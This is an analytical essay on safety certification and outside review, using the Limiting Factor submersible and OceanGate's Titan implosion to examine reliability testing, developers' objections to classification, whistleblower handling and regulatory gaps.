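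### How engineers manage with fewer tests

ReliaSoft, a maker of reliability software, describes how testers can use fewer samples by testing each for longer, if they know how the risk of failure changes with age. Engineers often describe that change with a number $\beta$, which is 1 if the risk stays constant and higher if the product wears out. Testing each sample for $k$ lifetimes divides the number needed by $k^\beta$. If $\beta$ is 3, testing for two lifetimes divides the number of samples by eight, so 29 can replace 230.

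But the tester has to know $\beta$. If it were really 1, those 29 samples would show only about 96 per cent reliability. Tests that use harsher conditions to speed up wear have a similar weakness. *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* points out that the tester has to assume a law for how much faster the product ages under the extra stress.

Testing to destruction gives more information per sample. Suppose a builder takes five model hulls to their working pressure and all survive. By the formula, this shows only 63 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. If the builder instead keeps raising the pressure and all five collapse between 1.9 and 2.1 times the working pressure, the evidence is much stronger. A similar hull would then fail at the working pressure only if it had a serious flaw that none of the five had, or was damaged later in life. The builder can therefore concentrate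 on finding flaws and measuring damage.

A physical model that correctly predicts both these collapse pressures and the strain-gauge readings lets the builder apply the results to other hulls and depths. Component tests also help, because it is much cheaper to wear out 230 small material samples or 230 seals than 230 submersibles. But parts can affect each other once assembled, so DNV GL wants tests of the complete system to concentrate on these interactions.

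A safety margin covers some of what the tests and calculations miss. A proof test shows that the margin exists on the day of the test, but not how fast the hull will weaken. The margin therefore needs to be large enough, and the inspections frequent enough, for someone to notice the damage before the margin runs out.

These savings depend on physical properties such as collapse pressure, which software doesn't have. DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012), an earlier edition of the recommended practice, includes a separate process for software. Fuhrmann reports that self-steering vessels are forcing classification societies to rethink rules written for predictable machinery and human crews. ABS tests control systems and decision-making algorithms in simulation before a vessel goes to sea. Simulation makes it practical to run 2,302 trials or far more, but the results apply to the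 real sea only as far as the simulator reproduces the situations the vessel will meet there.

### Limiting Factor

The Florida company Triton Submarines built *Limiting Factor*, a two-person submersible, for the explorer Victor Vescovo. DNV GL certified it for repeated dives to the deepest point in the ocean, almost 11 kilometres down. Only two earlier submersibles had reached that depth, and neither had gone back, according to *Full Ocean Depth Submersible*, a page from Vescovo's own company, Caladan Oceanic. *Limiting Factor* is therefore a good test of the argument, made by some submersible builders, that classification cannot keep up with new designs.

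According to DNV's *Dive to the ultimate abyss*, the society applied its existing rules for underwater technology to the pressure hull, the ballast, the electrical systems and other parts. Where those rules were not enough, the engineers did more detailed analyses and extended the tests to cover every load they could foresee. They pressure-tested essentially every component that would be exposed to the sea, even those that suppliers already rated for full ocean depth. Few test facilities could handle so much work, so Triton built its own chambers, which can reach 1,400 bar, compared with 1,127 bar at full ocean depth.

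Triton says in an interview, *Submersibles*, that it designs its hulls to withstand twice their maximum operating pressure. The Five Deeps expedition's own page, *Technology*, says that *Limiting Factor* was tested to 120 per cent of full ocean depth. In April 2019 Vescovo took it alone to 10,925 metres in the Mariana Trench. Five days later the DNV GL surveyor, Jonathan Struwe, went down in it with Patrick Lahey, the head of Triton.

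Lahey later told a US congressional hearing, in *Prepared Statement of Mr. Patrick Lahey* (2023), that the submersible had made 18 dives to full ocean depth. Even if those dives had been independent trials, they would show only about 88 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, so the dive record is only a small part of the reason to trust the hull.

The project took less than three years. These accounts come from the certifier, the builder and the owner, who all have reasons to praise it, but the certificate and the dives are hard to dispute. A classification society can certify a record-breaking submersible without delaying it for a decade.

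But *Limiting Factor* was less novel than its record suggests. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada notes that builders of deep-diving submersibles typically use steel or titanium and make the pressure hull a sphere. *Limiting Factor*'s hull was a titanium sphere with walls 90 millimetres thick. Its weld-free construction, its three windows for that depth and the plan to dive there repeatedly were unusual, but engineers already understood how such a sphere carries pressure. In DNV's table, the hull would probably get a 2 or a 3, mostly because of the depth. A carbon-fibre hull would start in the right-hand column, and a classification society would need much more evidence about how the material ages before it could use the same approach.

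Lahey said certification made the project "more difficult, time consuming and expensive". Vescovo could have had an experimental submersible instead, but he was going to pilot it himself and wanted to return safely. He also expected a certified craft to be easier to sell, and some scientific institutions would not let their staff dive in an uncertified one.

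## Why developers resist outside review

Victor Vescovo went through the trouble of certifying *Limiting Factor* partly because he was going to pilot it himself. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's founder and chief executive, also piloted his own submersible, *Titan*, but he took it to the *Titanic* without having it classed. The company explained why in a blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019), more than two years before *Titan* first carried passengers to the wreck. Several of the post's arguments are partly right, and AI companies now raise similar ones against mandatory audits.

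### New designs and old rules

OceanGate wrote that innovation "often falls outside of the existing industry paradigm". A rule that lists permitted materials, as the American Bureau of Shipping's does, can exclude a better material because nobody had used it when the list was written. An examiner who applies such a rule mechanically may block a safer design.

But OceanGate conceded in the same post that classification societies were willing to certify new designs. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada notes that DNV and the American Bureau of Shipping have rules for alternative materials. It also mentions a submersible with a spherical acrylic hull, built to a society's requirements, that can dive to 4,000 metres, which is deeper than the wreck of the *Titanic* at about 3,800 metres.

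A classification society would have wanted a great deal of testing for a carbon-fibre hull. According to the Canadian investigators, normal engineering practice would be to put full-scale models through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles. The lack of a standard meant that nobody knew how long such a hull would last, but OceanGate treated it as a reason to go ahead without a certifier.

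Old rules can also contain knowledge that nobody has written down as theory. In *The Titan Affair*, Venkatesh Rao describes pressure-vessel design as an old field that engineers have made acceptably safe by trial and error, without fully understanding it. On this view, Rush mistook justified caution for resistance to new ideas.

### Cost and delay

OceanGate's main complaint was that outside review took too long. It said that approving a new design often took several years, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation".

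Delay can do harm. If a new product is safer than the one it replaces, people keep using the less safe one during the review. A small company may run out of money while it waits. Examiners also have an incentive to delay, because people will blame them for approving a bad design but will probably never hear about a good one they held up.

But OceanGate had more time than its post implied. It began work on a carbon-fibre submersible in 2013, started discussing classification with DNV in 2016 and first took passengers to the *Titanic* in 2021. *Limiting Factor* took less than three years, including certification. A developer can also test a hull in a pressure chamber, or dive it empty, while a classification society reviews the design. In May 2019, less than three months after the post, OceanGate found a crack in *Titan*'s first hull and later replaced it, so avoiding review did not get that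 hull to the *Titanic* any sooner.

Money was a more serious constraint. OceanGate had trouble paying wages in 2017 and 2018, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the company later skipped tests to save money. A review is harder for a small company to afford than for a large one, because much of the work is the same whether the company plans to build one submersible or fifty.

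### Private and social incentives

Even a company that calculates the risks correctly may refuse a review that is worth doing. Suppose a firm worth $50 million runs a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. A $5 million review would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent. The expected benefits, in millions of dollars, are:

$$\text{to society: } (0.01-0.001)\times 1{,}000 = 9$$

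$$\text{to the firm: } (0.01-0.001)\times 50 = 0.45$$

The firm's benefit is at most $0.45 million because it cannot lose more than it has. Net of the review's cost, society as a whole gains $4 million, but the firm loses at least $4.55 million. On these figures, the firm would choose the review only if it had at least about $556 million to lose.

Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the law made the firm insure the whole $1 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million without the review and $1 million with it. The firm would then spend $5 million on the review to save $9 million in premiums. Without such a law, the firm has little reason to buy so much cover, because most of it would pay for other people's losses.

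By the same arithmetic, a review may not be worth its cost. If this review cut the chance of an accident only to 0.6 per cent, the benefit to society would be $4 million, which is less than the review costs. The calculation should also include the cost of delay, but only the part that is a loss to society. Society loses very little when a customer goes to an equally good competitor, even though the firm loses the sale.

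OceanGate had far less at stake than the firm in the example. The US accident investigation agency (NTSB, 2025) reports that *Titan* and its launch system were together worth about $4.2 million. Much of the cost of the accident fell on others. Eleven ships and four aircraft joined the search, and *Sacrificing Safety in the Name of Innovation* (Marchant and Marchant, 2024) puts the cost to the American and Canadian coast guards in the millions. It also argues that the loss turned the public against private deep-sea missions that might have benefited science.

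The law can widen the gap. American shipowners have long been able to limit their liability to what the vessel is worth after the accident. When the dive boat *Conception* burned in 2019, killing 34 people, the wreck was worth nothing, so the owners had little to pay. Congress later narrowed this protection for small passenger vessels.

### Who understands the design best

OceanGate also argued that outsiders "need to first be educated" before they can validate an innovation. That is true of almost any new machine, since an outsider who doesn't yet understand it may insist on irrelevant tests or miss a fault the builder would recognise at once.

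But an outsider has seen other people's designs fail, and doesn't need to know a design as well as its builder to ask for basic evidence about it. In 2020, a contractor analysing *Titan*'s second hull recommended measuring the strength and stiffness of the carbon-fibre material, because the analysis had used theoretical values. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the documents indicate that nobody did those tests. A certifier could have refused to continue without them.

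OceanGate's argument also depended on its inside experts staying. By the 2023 season the company had 15 employees and no director of engineering, and the last person in that job had a background in software and electronics. A classification society would have kept its own records and engineers as OceanGate's staff changed. The Canadian investigators describe independent oversight as one of the main defences against groupthink and confirmation bias, which they thought had probably both affected the company.

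OceanGate misleadingly said that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all relied on inside experts instead of outsiders. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, the agency licenses commercial launches, carries out safety inspections and verifies that vehicles meant to carry people operate as intended. SpaceX was also developing its crew capsule under a NASA contract, and NASA certified the capsule in 2020. However, US law mostly stops the FAA from making rules to protect the people on board.

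### Secrets and lawsuits

Secrecy is one of two common objections missing from OceanGate's post. It would have made little sense coming from a company that advertised its carbon-fibre hull and monitoring system, but other developers have more to protect. A certifier sees drawings, manufacturing methods and failed tests, and may work for a competitor the following month.

A confidentiality agreement addresses much of the concern about secrecy, and the certifier can review the most sensitive material at the developer's premises. But if the certifier publishes only the word "approved", the public cannot judge whether it did a good job. A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard, the limits of the approval and the outcome, and keep the drawings private. Makers have a stronger case for keeping a resin recipe secret than for hiding that a hull made from it collapsed too early.

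The other objection is that lawyers can use a reviewer's findings in court. A written warning may help prove that the company knew about a danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise against asking for a review. Lawmakers have addressed a similar problem in marine investigations. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) cites a federal law that keeps marine casualty investigation reports out of civil proceedings, which lets investigators write candidly.

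Extending that protection to reviews before an accident would be harder to justify, because victims would lose evidence and companies would have less to fear from ignoring a warning. A narrower law could protect the reviewer's opinions while leaving the test results available to a court. Even a company that avoids review can have warnings on its record. In 2017, the supplier of *Titan*'s viewport told OceanGate that the window was rated to only about 650 metres, although nobody had hired the supplier as a certifier.

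### Accidents caused by operators

OceanGate said that operator error causes the vast majority of marine and aviation accidents, and that classification does little to identify bad operators. The second claim is largely right, because classification leaves daily decisions to the operator.

The first claim is less informative than it seems, because accident records come largely from ships and aircraft that outsiders have already inspected. Suppose that operator error causes 40 accidents a year and that, without inspection, faulty design would cause another 100. If inspection prevents 90 of the design accidents, ten will remain, and operator error will account for 80 per cent of recorded accidents. Without inspection, it would account for only 29 per cent. A low rate of mechanical failure among inspected vessels therefore doesn't show that an uninspected one is safe.

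OceanGate offered its own checks instead of classification. Before each dive, staff scored 25 risk factors, including weather, currents, crew fatigue and maintenance. A total above 48 counted as a "strike", and three strikes meant cancelling the dive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reports that the last dive scored 35. OceanGate also drew a slight vacuum inside the cabin at the start of each dive to check a seal, which was sensible but did not test the strength of the hull.

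OceanGate put the most emphasis on sensors that listened for breaking fibres and measured strain. It said they would reveal damage "well before situations become life-threatening", and pointed out that classed submersibles had to repeat their depth test only every three years. But it could take more than three and a half hours to surface from the *Titanic*'s depth and get everyone out, and OceanGate had never shown that the sensors would give that much warning. Frequent monitoring is useful only if someone knows which readings come before a failure, and how long before. OceanGate said that no classification society covered the system, but a society could have used technology qualification to ask for evidence that the sensors would give enough warning.

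OceanGate was right that classification by itself does not make a dive safe, but that is a reason to have someone review the operation as well as the vessel. The international guidelines for passenger submersibles already recommend the International Safety Management Code. OceanGate lacked both the safety management system and the designated person with direct access to top management that the Code requires.

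### Reasons that companies seldom state

A certifier takes away some of the developer's control over the schedule. OceanGate could dive to the *Titanic* only in late spring and summer, and when it cancelled a dive it gave passengers credit instead of a refund. In 2023 its charter of the support ship ended on 25 June, and another client had booked the ship after that. By the fatal dive on 18 June, four missions that season had passed without a dive to the wreck, and passengers were waiting. If a surveyor had demanded a hull inspection that month, OceanGate might have lost the season's remaining *Titanic* dives, whereas the chief executive could overrule an employee who asked for the same inspection.

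Developers may also fear having a refusal on record. A company that has never applied for certification can say that it is unnecessary or that the company is still working towards it, but after a refusal it would find customers and insurers much harder to persuade. OceanGate's post described a planned dive with a marine surveyor as an "interim step in the path to classification". The surveyor would provide a statement that *Titan* had completed the dive, which is much less than approving its design. A surveyor from Lloyd's Register did attend a dive in April 2019, but the Canadian investigators found nothing to indicate that Lloyd's Register issued the statement.

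That August, OceanGate began to register *Titan* in the Bahamas, but stopped after the authorities said that the submersible would need to be classed to operate in Bahamian waters. The company may have feared a refusal, but cost and delay would also explain why it stopped. OceanGate did want some of the credibility that comes with class. It said in its post that *Antipodes*, its first submersible, had "always been ABS classed", but the investigators found that OceanGate had not kept it in class.

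Rush was willing to risk his own life, which neither money nor reputation explains. He seems to have trusted his own judgement over that of his critics. Rob McCallum, who runs an ocean expedition company, had urged him to get *Titan* classed. In emails quoted by Fortune (2023), Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry using safety as an argument against innovation. Founders often need to ignore discouraging advice to build anything new, and established companies do sometimes use safety rules to keep out competitors. But a founder who assumes every critic has that motive cannot recognise a correct warning. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate typically rejected outside advice that went against its preferred approach.

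### Commercial human spaceflight

In spaceflight, developers have persuaded the US Congress to delay most rules protecting the people on board. A 2004 law gave the FAA authority over commercial launches with people aboard, but delayed its power to regulate those people's safety by eight years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), Congress has extended this "learning period" several times, and it now ends on 1 January 2028.

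The bar has exceptions. The FAA can restrict a design feature or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. It can also set requirements for the crew, because the crew help protect the public on the ground. Passengers mostly depend on informed consent. The operator must tell them about the risks in writing, and according to FAA slides (2024), passengers and operators must also waive claims against each other.

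Supporters of the bar say that the industry is too young for the FAA to know what to require. An industry committee convened by the agency reported in April 2025 that it saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework" and doubted that the FAA had the resources to write and enforce one. The safety record also looks good so far, with no deaths among tourists or government astronauts on US commercial spaceflights, although a test flight in 2014 killed a pilot.

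That record is still short. GAO, the US government's audit office, lists 38 commercial space operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2023. Even if those had been independent trials of the same vehicle, they would show only about 94 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence.

Opponents of the learning period argue that the industry has had long enough. In a 2023 assessment that Congress required, the research organisation RAND recommended letting the period expire. The FAA told Congress the same year that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. GAO found in 2024 that the industry had been slow to develop its own human safety standards, and critics say that each extension removes the pressure to finish them. The industry committee replied that the pace matched the industry's "minimal growth". That is a fair point given how few flights there are, but nobody has defined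 how much growth or learning would be enough, and the FAA's own indicators of readiness have no measurable thresholds.

There is a more general argument for waiting, because early rules can be bad ones and experience shows which harms need attention. Frazier (2026), in a policy brief for the James Madison Institute, describes America's traditional approach to technology as "try first and regulate later", and gives steamboats as an example. But steamboats also show the harm that waiting can do. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, three months after the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and the regulations took another forty years to mature.

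Informed consent works best when the company knows the risk. *Titan*'s passengers could agree that the dive was dangerous, but OceanGate couldn't tell them whether the chance of death was one in 10,000 or one in ten. Their consent also did nothing for the people who had to search for them. The case for the bar is therefore strongest when a few well-informed adventurers take flights that put nobody else at risk, and it weakens as companies sell more tickets.

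### When resistance is justified

A developer has good grounds to object when a rule prescribes a design instead of a result. For a submersible, a performance standard would specify how much pressure the hull must withstand, for how many dives and with what margin. In 2015 OceanGate was aiming for a hull that could make 10,000 dives and was willing to accept 1,000. A certifier could have asked it to prove the lower figure without setting any rule on carbon fibre. The FAA plans to write performance-based rules for spaceflight once the bar expires.

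Developers can also reasonably object to a reviewer who works for a competitor, has no deadline or keeps adding requirements after the tests have begun. They should then ask for a different reviewer, a timetable or a right of appeal. Some reviews aren't worth doing, especially when the only person at risk is an owner who understands the danger.

Jason Neubauer, who chaired the U.S. Coast Guard investigation into *Titan*, accepted part of the innovators' complaint. He called for stronger oversight, but also for "clear options" for operators whose ideas fall outside the existing rules. If a developer with a good new design knows at the start what evidence the examiner will accept, it can plan the tests and raise enough money to pay for them.

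## The Titan submersible

OceanGate never agreed with an outside examiner on what evidence *Titan*'s hull would need, and it never gathered most of that evidence itself. Three agencies have investigated the implosion. The US Coast Guard led the work and published its report in August 2025. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* in 2025, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada published its report in June 2026.

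### The carbon-fibre hull

Stockton Rush wanted a submersible that could carry five people and that ordinary ships could launch. Carbon fibre is lighter than steel or titanium, and a cylinder has more usable room than a sphere of the same volume. OceanGate therefore used a carbon-fibre cylinder for the middle of *Titan*'s pressure hull, 2.54 metres long with walls 12.7 centimetres thick. It glued a titanium ring to each end and bolted a titanium dome to each ring. The front dome was also the only door, and staff had to bolt and unbolt it from outside.

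OceanGate first tested one-third scale models. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, all four pressure tests between December 2015 and July 2016 ended in failure. In two of them a carbon-fibre dome gave way, so OceanGate switched to titanium domes. In the other two, the cylinder had metal plates on its ends and failed at pressures equivalent to depths of 4,200 and 4,465 metres, 11 to 18 per cent deeper than the *Titanic*. OceanGate had said it would accept a safety factor no lower than 1.5, meaning that the hull should survive to at least one and a half times its working depth, or 5,700 metres for the *Titanic*. Despite these results, OceanGate built a full-size hull.

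### David Lochridge's report

By January 2018 the first full-size submersible was nearly complete. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected it before the engineers were due to hand it over to him. A coating already covered the cylinder, so he looked at pieces trimmed off its ends and saw voids and delaminations, places where the layers of carbon fibre had separated. He also found badly machined grooves for the seals. He asked for the viewport's pressure-test results, and he wanted to see the results of a full inspection of the cylinder and its glued joints before anyone dived.

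Lochridge sent his findings to Rush and the other directors. On 19 January, according to the NTSB, Rush recorded a conversation with Lochridge in which he said that Lochridge clearly had little confidence in the engineering. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

Lochridge complained to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to punish seamen for reporting safety violations. He told OSHA's investigator that the trimmed pieces were "like Swiss cheese". OceanGate then sued him, alleging among other things that he had broken a non-disclosure agreement. The two sides settled, and Lochridge dropped his complaint.

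The Coast Guard was the agency that could have inspected the submersible. OSHA typically wrote to it when opening and closing such cases, but neither the OSHA investigator nor the Coast Guard officer in charge of marine inspection could later recall any contact about this one. They may have forgotten a letter, since several years had passed, but the Coast Guard never inspected *Titan*.

Lochridge's warning therefore seems to have gone no further than OSHA. One reason is that the investigator in a retaliation case has to decide whether the dismissal was lawful, not whether the hull is sound. The case also depended on Lochridge continuing it while his former employer was suing him. If OSHA had passed his technical claims to a marine inspector on the first day, the inspector could have pursued them even after his complaint ended. Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight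 of submersibles* reports that the Coast Guard's investigators listed an ineffective whistleblower process under the Act among the factors in the accident.

Lochridge told the Coast Guard's hearing, "I knew that hull would fail," according to The Jerusalem Post. The hull he inspected did fail, without killing anyone. In spring 2019, people aboard heard cracking on six dives in the Bahamas, and staff then found a crack in the cylinder. The director of engineering told Rush that the hull was "done" and refused to approve that summer's expedition to the *Titanic*. He also lost his job. More cracks appeared in a pressure test that October, and OceanGate scrapped the cylinder.

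Lochridge had inspected an earlier hull, so he could not have seen the particular flaws in the one that imploded in 2023. But the NTSB found porosity and voids in pieces trimmed from this second cylinder too. Someone at OceanGate could have repeated his inspection at very little cost.

### The letter from the industry

In February 2018, members of the Marine Technology Society's submersible group, which brings together builders and operators of crewed submersibles, met at a conference and decided to write to Rush. Dozens of people signed the letter, which expressed "unanimous concern" about *Titan* and the planned *Titanic* dives and urged OceanGate to test a prototype with a classification society as witness. The Society never formally sent the letter, but the group's chair told Rush what it contained.

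One signatory also complained to Rush that OceanGate's website implied *Titan* was classed. The signatory said Rush replied that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable". OceanGate later changed the website to call *Titan* an "experimental submersible", although neither the Coast Guard nor the classification societies have an experimental category for vessels that carry passengers.

The signatories could only try to persuade. Their letter also warned that an accident would have serious consequences for the whole industry. This was true, but it may have made the letter easier for Stockton Rush to dismiss, because he already thought his critics were protecting their own businesses.

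### The second hull

OceanGate started again in 2020 under a new director of engineering, using carbon fibre that came with the resin already in it. The fibres in two new scale models wrinkled, and both models failed well short of the *Titanic*'s depth. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada puts the failures at 3,000 and 3,300 metres. The NTSB says one model imploded at 2,800 metres and staff stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail.

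The manufacturer, Electroimpact, then insisted on building the full-size cylinder in five layers, each about an inch thick and hardened before the next went on. Thinner layers are less likely to wrinkle. OceanGate objected to the cost, so Electroimpact paid. To save money, OceanGate did not build a scale model this way, so the first cylinder made this way was the one people dived in. It also wrinkled. Staff ground the raised areas flat, which cut through some of the fibres and left the wrinkles underneath.

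The finished hull passed four pressure tests in early 2021, the deepest simulating 4,200 metres, and that summer *Titan* reached the *Titanic* for the first time. Early in the season, on 30 June, the front dome fell off with people inside, because staff had been fastening it with only four of its 18 bolts to save time. Nobody was hurt, and OceanGate began using all 18. The company could learn from this mistake because everyone survived it, but a hull failure at depth would kill everyone aboard.

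By the end of 2022, *Titan* had reached the wreck 13 times. At best, that record gives 90 per cent confidence that its reliability was at least about 84 per cent.

### The bang in July 2022

On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* was surfacing from a dive to the *Titanic*, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. Staff and passengers were later told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." *Titan* made three more dives that month, two of them to the wreck.

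The hull carried gauges that measured strain, the slight change in its shape under pressure. In a sound hull, strain plotted against depth forms a straight line. The NTSB found straight lines for the dives up to the one with the bang, but some of the lines from the next three dives curved near the surface and straightened further down. The NTSB attributed this to separated layers in the cylinder, which moved independently near the surface but responded much as an intact hull would at depth.

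OceanGate had the same readings but missed the change. It plotted strain and depth side by side against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another.

OceanGate could not afford to ship *Titan* home after the season, so it left the submersible outdoors in St John's, Newfoundland, until February 2023. Any water inside the carbon fibre could have frozen and forced the layers further apart. That spring the company began towing *Titan* to sea on its launch platform instead of carrying it on a ship's deck. On one voyage in May, the platform partly sank twice with *Titan* on it.

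### The last dive

On 18 June 2023 Rush took *Titan* down with three paying passengers and a *Titanic* expert who had made 37 dives to the wreck. *Titan* had not yet gone below ten metres that year. The descent began at 9:14 a.m. At 10:47 the support ship received a message that the crew had dropped two weights, at a depth of about 3,350 metres. About five seconds later the ship received *Titan*'s last position, and then a camera on the ship recorded a bang. Allowing for the time the sound took to reach the surface, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that the hull had imploded about two seconds before the bang was recorded.

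It is unclear whether the crew had any warning. The NTSB describes dropping two weights at that depth as a standard way to slow the descent. The Canadian investigators note that OceanGate's written procedure called for dropping them much closer to the sea bed, which was still about 500 metres below. The implosion destroyed the sensor data that might have shown whether the crew was warned.

The team on the ship assumed that the communication system had failed, as it had on earlier dives. OceanGate's protocol allowed an hour of silence, then time for *Titan* to surface, and then a three-hour search before anyone called for help. The team contacted rescuers at 18:55, eight hours after the implosion. The delay caused no deaths, but if *Titan* had been stuck on the bottom, the people aboard would have used a twelfth of their four-day air supply in that time. A remotely operated vehicle found the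 wreckage on 22 June.

### Why the hull failed

Calculations for OceanGate predicted that the second cylinder would survive to about 7,500 metres. They assumed perfectly shaped layers and textbook values for the material, and OceanGate never measured the strength of what it had built. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada later cut 18 samples from a trimmed end piece. The safety factor was 3.05 along the cylinder's length but 1.11 around its circumference, where the layers were wavy. The lower figure was below OceanGate's own minimum, which it had already reduced from 1.5 to 1.25.

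A hull with so little margin can survive several dives and still be wearing out. Engineers often estimate such damage by assuming that each dive uses up a fraction of the hull's life:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{1}{N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of dives the hull could survive at the stress of dive $i$, and the hull should fail when $D$ reaches 1. The Canadian investigators estimated how much of the hull's life 24 deep dives and pressure tests had used. They calculated less than 0.00001 per cent for a flawless cylinder of *Titan*'s design, but more than 82 per cent using the weakest sample from a second end piece. At the higher rate, the hull would have lasted no more than about 29 such dives. OceanGate had originally wanted 10,000.

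This estimate does not fully explain the implosion, since 82 per cent is below the failure point, and a hull as strong as the best sample should have survived. But the samples came from the ends of the cylinder, and the middle may have been worse. The calculation also shows how much the manufacturing flaws mattered.

OceanGate relied on its monitoring system to make up for the missing tests. When a contractor asked in 2020 how the company had modelled fatigue, OceanGate answered that acoustic sensors would detect damage as it happened. Eight sensors counted the louder noises from breaking fibres. About 30 of these noises on one dive triggered a yellow warning, and 50 triggered a red one, which meant the pilot should abort.

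OceanGate had based those thresholds on the first hull and on scale models, none of which had the second hull's five-layer construction, so it did not know what noises the second hull would make before failing. The count also restarted with every dive, and three of the eight sensors recorded nothing in 2022. After the July bang, the sensors picked up some activity but never enough to trigger an alert. The system had no audible alarm, and according to The Jerusalem Post, the Coast Guard found that Rush was completely opposed to installing one.

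The company also had early evidence that a structure could fail with little warning. When a carbon-fibre dome failed in the 2015 test, the strain gauges showed nothing beforehand, apparently because the dome had buckled, or suddenly lost its shape. The NTSB concluded that buckling also destroyed *Titan*.

### How *Titan* escaped every authority

*Titan* belonged to an American company and had no foreign flag, so the Coast Guard considered it a US vessel. It carried paying passengers, so it needed a Coast Guard inspection. OceanGate did not register it in the United States or request an inspection.

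The company called its customers "mission specialists" and gave them small jobs such as cleaning. This probably made no legal difference. US law excludes crew from its definition of a passenger only if they are paid for their work aboard and have not paid for the trip, and these customers paid up to $250,000 to dive to the *Titanic*. A technician who had served in the Coast Guard raised the problem with Rush. According to the technician, Rush said that if the Coast Guard became a problem "he would buy himself a congressman". The technician then resigned.

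The rules were also confusing. In 1993 the Coast Guard published guidance that treated submersibles with six or fewer passengers as exempt from its inspection rules for small passenger vessels. Congress changed the law that December to cover any submersible with at least one paying passenger, but more than 30 years later the guidance still had the old definition. OceanGate had obtained Coast Guard letters designating its two earlier submersibles as research vessels, although it took paying clients on them.

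The *Titanic* lies outside Canada's exclusive economic zone, but OceanGate sailed from St John's with Canadian ships. Several Canadian agencies knew part of what it was doing:

- Transport Canada's policy staff learned in 2019 or 2020 that the company would carry paying passengers. Its safety staff decided in 2021 that the submersible's operation was outside the department's jurisdiction, and the department regarded *Titan* as cargo on the support ship.
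- A fisheries department observer sailed with OceanGate in July 2021. The observer reported back that no regulator had approved *Titan*, that its hull material was unusual and that OceanGate had no insurance. Transport Canada did not know this.
- A marine security centre in Halifax circulated a briefing note that wrongly gave *Titan* a US flag.
- The border agency granted permits to bring *Titan* into the country.

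Transport Canada's 2005 policy required passenger submersibles to be in class, but it covered only domestic voyages, few staff knew about it, and the department had not put it on its website. An official who had all this information might still have doubted that Canada could stop dives on the high seas. But the official could reasonably have asked for *Titan*'s registration papers, which did not exist.

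The Bahamas insisted that *Titan* be classed, but three years later it sponsored the company's successful application to do research from a Canadian ship.

### Where the three investigations differ

| | US Coast Guard | NTSB | Transportation Safety Board of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the hull failed | At a glued joint near the front, or in the carbon fibre near it | Layers separated, then part of the cylinder buckled | Damage built up with each deep dive |
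| Main failings at OceanGate | Poor design, certification, maintenance and inspection; a toxic culture | Inadequate engineering and a flawed analysis of sensor data | Strength never measured, monitoring that did not work, poor risk management |
| Failings in oversight | Inadequate rules and an ineffective whistleblower process | Voluntary guidance and unsuitable US rules | Reliance on voluntary action and agencies that shared too little |
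| Recommendations | 17 | 4 | 6 |

The shipping news site gCaptain reported the two possible failure points that the Coast Guard identified. They are consistent with the other accounts because separated layers at the front of the cylinder could have weakened that area first.

The agencies disagree more about when the hull was damaged. The NTSB traces the first detectable damage to the bang in July 2022 and thinks something else, perhaps ice or towing, damaged the hull again before the last dive. The Canadian investigators would not say whether the bang caused the change in the strain readings, because OceanGate never inspected the hull properly afterwards. They found that in August 2021, strain at one gauge rose 21 per cent faster over the first 300 metres than over the dive as a whole. Four days after the bang, it rose 98 per cent faster. The 21 per cent figure may mean that damage had begun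 in the first season. A study for the Canadians found that towing alone had probably not stressed the hull enough to matter, although the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* still include transport among the possible sources of defects.

They even disagree about *Antipodes*, which the NTSB says stayed in class throughout OceanGate's ownership.

The Coast Guard criticized Rush himself most harshly. Its investigators said he would probably have faced criminal charges if he had survived (Michigan Public, 2025).

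### What has changed since

The Coast Guard recommended that submersibles meet the standards of a recognised classification society, and that operators file dive and emergency plans beforehand. gCaptain reports that the Coast Guard also proposed a formal agreement with OSHA on complaints under the Seaman's Protection Act. This was the only recommendation on whistleblowing from the three agencies. The NTSB wants the Coast Guard to write rules after an expert panel has studied the industry, which would be slower but might produce rules that fit submersibles better. It also wants the Coast Guard to correct its 1993 guidance and press for the international guidelines to be made compulsory.

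Two of Canada's six recommendations concern those guidelines. Under the other four, Transport Canada would decide which uncertified Canadian vessels should be inspected, do the same for unregistered vessels, collect information from other departments, and require a joint safety plan when separate groups work from one ship.

The clearest reform so far is to the complaint process Lochridge used. The Coast Guard and OSHA have set up joint training and procedures for complaints under the Act. Canada issued its bulletin on passenger submersibles in April 2026, but cannot enforce it. In May 2026 an international working group was still drafting guidance on submersible rescue, and a new international standard on crew competence was close to publication. The international guidelines were still voluntary in June 2026.

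### What classification would probably have caught

Nobody can know how a classification society would have handled *Titan*, but its rules and the investigators' evidence allow some inferences.

The American Bureau of Shipping's proof test would probably have been enough to stop *Titan*. The test requires a 25 per cent margin, so *Titan*, which OceanGate rated to 4,000 metres, would have had to withstand the pressure at 5,000 metres. OceanGate stopped testing at 4,200 metres because its contractor's analysis showed that the front dome might deform around the viewport. Under the Bureau's rule, a test to that depth supports a rating of only 3,360 metres, which is too shallow to reach the *Titanic*.

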